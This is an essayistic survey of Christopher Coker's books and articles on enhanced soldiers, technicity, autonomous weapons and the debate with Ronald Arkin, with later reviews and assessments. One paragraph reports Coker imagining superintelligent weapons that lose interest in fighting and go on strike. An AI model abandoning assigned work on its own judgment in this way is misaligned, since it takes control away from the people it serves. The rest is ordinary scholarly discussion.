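Coker took the idea of technicity from William Gibson's science fiction and David Tomas's commentary on it. Technicity is identity based on how a person's body has been altered, rather than on class, ethnicity or nation. In Gibson's story "Johnny Mnemonic" (1981), a bodyguard named Molly has enhanced eyes and scalpels that slide out of her fingertips. Coker described her as a customised product with little respect for people unlike her. According to Tomas, such cyborgs admire technical skill and speed in each other.

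Armies see themselves as culturally distinct from civilians, with their own code of honour and duty. Anyone who accepts that code can in principle join, and an enemy who lives by a similar code can earn respect. Coker feared that biology would replace culture as the basis of this respect. Altered soldiers would then form a caste and admire only people altered in the same way.

Gibson's story gives this fear less support than Coker suggests. Molly defeats a heavily modified assassin on a dance floor wired for sound, and the narrator says culture shock killed the assassin. Drugs wear off and implants go out of date, so they are a poor basis for a lasting caste. Inherited genetic changes would be a better basis, but Coker thought genetically engineered soldiers were a long way off.

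### Habermas and Rorty

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to redesigning people. He argued that people can see their lives as their own, and one another as equals, partly because nobody else designed them. Children can challenge their upbringing and later reject it, but they cannot reject genes that their parents chose. Habermas accepted genetic intervention against serious disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree to it.

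Coker used this argument to warn that armies and parents might treat the body as an object to modify at will, which would threaten what Habermas called our "self-understanding as members of the same species". The objection applies most directly to soldiers designed before birth, like the military geniuses the government breeds in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, another of Coker's examples. It is weaker for an adult volunteer who accepts an implant, provided he can refuse without ending his career.

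Coker then quoted the American philosopher Richard Rorty, without giving a source, as saying that humanity is a process of becoming human and that "our humanity is on loan from others" to the extent that we acknowledge theirs. Rorty did reject the idea of a human essence. In a passage quoted in *Dehumanisation or Humanism Without Humans* (2024), he denied that people share "a deep true self" and pointed to "little, superficial similarities" such as cherishing our parents and children.

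Rorty's view works as a reply to Habermas, though Coker did not present it as one. If there is no human essence to damage, altering a soldier's body cannot by itself make him less human, and what counts is how he and others treat each other. An altered soldier who captures an unaltered enemy still acknowledges the man's humanity if he sees that the man is frightened and misses his children. The real danger of technicity is that he will stop doing so and see only a slow and obsolete body.

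Coker ended the article by asking whether Western warriors would come to think of themselves as genetically different from soldiers in other societies. On Rorty's view, the enemy's opinion also matters. A man who can neither frighten nor hurt his opponent may not see that opponent as a fellow soldier.

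## How readers judged the book and how Coker changed his mind

The publisher's page for Coker's book prints two endorsements. Michael Evans, who wrote the foreword, called it a "fine book" that should be "required reading" for anyone who wants to understand war more deeply. Andrew Linklater, a professor at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, called it important and exciting and admired its "remarkable range of sources". Neither man says there whether Coker was right. Independent reviews from the first two years after publication are hard to find, and the reviews discussed below are all of Coker's later books.

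Scholars who used the book show more clearly how people read it. Henriksen built on its concept of the warrior. Kamieński, who quoted its passage on Ajax, used Coker's vocabulary to warn that a drug against trauma "threatens to instrumentalize away the existential element of war". He also cited *Jarhead*, Anthony Swofford's memoir of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a Marine sniper reads the *Iliad* in his Humvee. The sniper wants to be a Homeric warrior, but soldiers like him often do not get permission to fire. Kamieński thinks modern weapons and strategy leave no place for such a warrior, which is nearly the opposite of what the book's publisher had promised.

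### A hollowed-out profession

Coker himself soon made similar arguments. In *The Warrior Ethos*, Coker (2007) argued that warriors face growing supervision of what they do and even what they think. He wrote that technology threatened their agency and that the existential dimension of war was "fast being hollowed out". The 2004 book's subtitle had referred to the "re-enchantment of war", but three years later he wanted to explain why so many aspiring warriors were becoming "disenchanted with their profession".

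Coker had reversed the position in the publisher's description of the 2004 book. His own article of that year was more uneasy, though, and compared with it he had mostly shifted his emphasis.

In the 2007 book, Coker also narrowed the meaning of "warrior". He thought an American Marine could be one, but not a suicide bomber or an al-Qaeda fighter. According to *Death of the warrior ethos*, a review first published by the online magazine spiked in February 2008, Coker excluded such fighters because they are not accountable to any society. This partly provides the clearer definition that Henriksen wanted. It also means that finding meaning in fighting is not enough to make someone a warrior, since a jihadist may find it too.

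The reviewer in spiked admired the book but thought Coker was "in danger of overstating the role of technology". The reviewer argued that Western societies had first lost confidence in humanity and in any common purpose, and then turned to machines and management to fill the gap. One example is the Deepcut barracks in England, where four young soldiers died of gunshot wounds between 1995 and 2002. By one count, 17 inquiries followed, and the reviewer thought this obsession with risk had paralysed the army.

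This objection weakens Coker's hope in 2004 as much as his fear in 2007. If war lost its meaning because citizens no longer believe in anything worth dying for, an implant cannot restore that meaning. The objection is strongest for the metaphysical dimension, because how a family views a soldier's death depends on what they and their neighbours believe about the cause. It is weaker for the existential dimension, because the longbow changed what a medieval knight's courage could achieve even though his society had strong beliefs.

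### Geeks and Greeks

Coker returned to the altered soldier in *Warrior Geeks* (2013), where he described three changes: electronic systems that would let the military read and mould soldiers' thoughts and emotions, robots that would share the battlefield with people, and drugs that would re-engineer the warrior. The electronic systems and drugs were already in his 2004 article. In the earlier argument, at least as the publisher presented it, robots were part of the nightmare that other commentators were predicting.

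The "geeks" of the title are scientists and engineers who, in Coker's words, "wish to purge war of its existential and metaphysical elements". He contrasted them with the ancient Greeks, who valued the humanity of those who fight. Reviewing the book for Global Policy, Bousquet summarised its thesis as a warning that the military's attempt to produce compliant, predictable soldiers may succeed only by sacrificing our humanity. Bousquet thought Coker dealt more pointedly with genetics, neuroscience, drugs and artificial intelligence (AI) than he had in his 2002 and 2004 books.

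Coker still denied that humanity is an essence and called it "a continuous and precarious process of becoming human", so it is not obvious what technology could take away. Bousquet's review suggests that it could take away relationships. A soldier whom the military treats as one unit in a network loses his independence, and with it the chance to be another man's comrade or respectful enemy. People become human partly through such relationships, so a technology that ended them could stop the process even if there is no fixed human nature to damage.

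Coker also argued against letting machines make moral decisions. His opponent was the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who believed that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers because they would reason without panic or anger. In Bousquet's account, Coker had two replies:

- Moral agency needs a body and the capacity for emotion, empathy and imagination, which no AI of 2013 could begin to emulate.
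- War confronts people with dilemmas that have no clean answer, and somebody has to commit to a choice and bear responsibility for it.

The first reply depends partly on the state of technology, which has advanced a great deal since 2013. Coker could still answer that imitating empathy is not the same as having it. The second reply holds up better today. Suppose a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint and a guard shoots the driver, a father rushing a sick child to hospital. The guard can explain himself, stand trial and regret what he did. If an autonomous gun fires by the same rule, its designers and commanders may still be to blame, but nobody faced that driver and decided to shoot. Arkin could reply that the driver would prefer whichever guard was less likely to shoot him. Coker's argument shows what a society would lose by delegating the decision to a machine, but not that this loss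 always outweighs the lives a more accurate machine might save.

Bousquet expected some readers to find the warrior "too martial and aristocratic a figure" to mourn, and told them to consider these moral decisions instead. This is good advice. Even a reluctant conscript can bear responsibility for a shot, so the case against Arkin does not depend on admiring warriors.

### Praise and resistance

Most of the reviewers whom the publisher, Hurst, quotes on its page for Coker's *Warrior Geeks* read the book as a warning. The American historian Victor Davis Hanson, in the Times Literary Supplement, understood it to describe a war with "no courage, no cowardice, no patriotism". The reviewer for Nature thought Coker mainly worried that military science was getting out of control and would dehumanise us.

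Hurst also quotes Steve Redhead's praise for Coker's "breathtaking" range of sources, but omits his reservations. In a Times Higher Education review of *Warrior Geeks*, Redhead (2013) complained that Coker accepted "too many conflicting and contradictory perspectives on power" and its relationship to military technology. Redhead preferred Paul Hirst's *War and Power in the 21st Century* (2001). His complaint fits the way Coker worked. Coker collected insights from philosophers, scientists and film-makers without always asking whether they agreed, as with Habermas and Rorty in the 2004 article.

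Redhead also doubted that people can ever be fully post-human, but his evidence was only an anecdote about the band New Order. The band meant their 1983 single "Blue Monday" to sound as if machines played all of it. Someone accidentally wiped the robotic vocal, so the singer Bernard Sumner had to sing the line himself.

Adrian Weale, an army officer of 27 years' experience, raised a more substantial challenge in *The Drone Delusion*, a review for Literary Review. He argued that a veteran of the Second World War would recognise most of the equipment in use today, and might have encountered guided weapons, jets and ballistic missiles. When Weale joined, officers wrote a brigade's orders on stencils. They now use laptops in the field, which is slightly quicker, but the orders have become longer. He dismissed drones as "little more than a curiosity" and saw evolution rather than the revolution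 Coker described.

Weale was wrong about drones. *Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, 2025) cites a Royal United Services Institute estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Weale's scepticism is more convincing about the soldier's body, because a veteran of 1945 would recognise a modern soldier's amphetamines as well as the rifle.

### From tools to collaborators

In November 2017 Coker gave the annual Kenneth Waltz lecture at Aberystwyth, and he published an edited version as *Still 'the human thing'?* (2018). The title comes from the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, who called war "the human thing". Coker asked whether it would remain so as machines changed from tools into collaborators.

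Coker took from the French sociologist Bruno Latour the idea that agency, the power to act and make a difference, depends partly on equipment. Nobody can drive in a nail without something like a hammer. Animals can play the same role as tools. A horse delivered roughly seven times the power of a man and gave armies speed, and Coker noted that the German army still mobilised 2.7 million horses in the Second World War. Although horses did not intend any of this, they greatly increased what their riders could do.

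Coker thought digital technology was different because people were now giving machines the power to manage them. In 2004 he described software meant to check a pilot's condition. By 2018 he was reporting, based on a 2011 newspaper story, that the military monitored drone pilots' brain rhythms, heart rate and eye movements. If a pilot seemed too stressed, the military could "shut off" that pilot and transfer control to someone else, even if the pilot thought he could carry on.

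Coker kept some of his 2004 hope when he wrote about women. He repeated a theory that women could hunt with spear-throwers as effectively as men but could not master the bow, which needs more upper-body strength, and that war then became a male activity. Modern technology reduces the importance of strength. Women made up 15 per cent of the US armed forces and had been able to serve in combat roles since 2016, and Coker wrote that some were following Nietzsche's advice to become what they are. This is a smaller version of the re-enchantment argument, since technology lets people become warriors who otherwise could not, though here it does so without implants or drugs. The claim about modern women is better supported than the one about prehistory, for which Coker's source was an article in The Times.

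Coker also gave Arkin's side more credit than Bousquet's account of the 2013 book suggests. He quoted a roboticist, identified in his notes as Arkin, who said that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He listed reasons to agree: soldiers take revenge after heavy losses, dehumanise their enemies, receive unclear orders and sometimes enjoy killing. A robot would not feel loyalty to its own side or suffer from information overload. But he suspected that this was wishful thinking, because a robot would be only as ethical as the program its makers chose to give it.

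Coker thought the immediate danger was that people might let machines "not nearly as intelligent as ourselves" make life-or-death decisions. That authority alone would make a machine extremely dangerous. He also imagined that superintelligent weapons might lose interest in fighting and go on strike, which would end human involvement in war. He was most depressed by the thought that machines would copy us, conclude that war is what humans do, and help us wage it more effectively.

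In 2004 Coker put his hopes in technology that enters the warrior's body. By 2018 he was writing mostly about machines that work beside the warrior or decide for him. That change of subject probably explains much of the change in his mood, since a weapon, however good, cannot make a soldier braver if he is absent from the fight.

### The last essay

In a 2019 University of Oxford interview, *Will War still need us?*, Coker explained why humans would probably keep control and agency in war even as machines became more autonomous, so he had not simply grown more pessimistic.

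In his July 2023 essay, submitted shortly before he died, Coker was more cautious about prediction in general. He recommended scepticism about the pace of technological change and observed that "the future is rarely the end of a trend line". This is a fair criticism of his own earlier forecasts about the armies of 2050, which he had extrapolated from the history of doping in sport and the mapping of the genome.

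Coker also dropped the common fear that drone pilots would lose the habit of moral judgement because they killed through a screen. He wrote that this "moral de-skilling" "hasn't happened". He gave no evidence, but the admission weakens his own bleak forecast of 2002. He now had a subtler fear, that people who work constantly with computers might begin to think like them, so that the artificial intelligence we are creating "may turn out to be our own". He compared this with the effect of the machine gun, which in the late nineteenth century led Western powers to see war in terms of efficiency and to regard anyone who kept resisting as unreasonable.

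In 2004 Coker had called a chapter "The Death of Sacrifice". By 2023 he was describing a European society, Ukraine, where people were willing to sacrifice themselves in response to Russia's invasion, without any help from biotechnology. He wrote that no state could wage war unless its citizens were willing to put themselves in danger, and that Ukraine showed this very clearly. He still asked what people would sacrifice their lives for in the future.

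### Recent assessments

The war in Ukraine has also shaped how others read Coker. Quillette's *The Last of the Human Warriors* (2024), an appreciation published a year after his death, presents the warrior as the subject on which he thought best. It expresses doubt that Western states can still supply warriors after nearly eight decades of peaceful consumption, a worry Coker already had in 2004.

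The fullest assessment so far is *Coker on War*, a collection that Hurst published in September 2026. It has ten chapters, an introduction and an epilogue. Coker supervised the doctorates of both editors, Michael John Williams and Christopher Ankersen. Bousquet wrote the chapter on the warrior, Ankersen the one on humanity, and Henriksen the one on strategic thinking. None of the chapter titles mentions biotechnology or re-enchantment. In an endorsement, the military historian Hew Strachan called Coker "sometimes infuriating but always illuminating" and the collection a fitting tribute to his thoughts on war.

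Bousquet was also a student of Coker's, as he explained in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), so his favourable review of 2013 came from someone who knew Coker. But he described Coker as a hands-off supervisor who never imposed his ideas, and Bousquet's own work usefully corrects Coker's. Bousquet divides modern warfare into periods dominated by the clock, the engine, the computer and the network. This resembles Coker's progression from the industrial worker to the information processor, except that Bousquet thinks the periods overlap. In Ukraine, he noted, machine guns, heavy artillery and trenches coexist with drone swarms, which suggests that the new weapons have not freed the warrior from industrial slaughter.

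Ferguson, a US Army officer writing in the Texas National Security Review in March 2025, took up Coker's phrase "post-human warfare". He cites *Waging War Without Warriors?* (2002) for it, although *The Future of War* has a chapter called "Towards Post Human Warfare". The earlier book suits his purpose because he is writing about machines that replace soldiers, not soldiers altered by technology. He argues that a war for survival between technological equals would escalate until only large numbers of people could decide it, and that Western armies are therefore taking a risk by shrinking while they buy drones. The British army fell from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950.

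Ferguson also cites Coker's claim in *Warrior Geeks* that war will stay humane only as long as people keep some place in the fighting. Ferguson's own examples show how little that guarantees, since people in a democracy decided to firebomb Tokyo and to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. He calls it "a puzzling leap of faith" to assume that keeping humans in control of AI weapons will make war ethical. These examples don't refute Coker's claim, because he treated human presence as necessary for humane war but not sufficient. But this leaves him with a weaker argument against Arkin, who had never denied that people were present at the worst atrocities.
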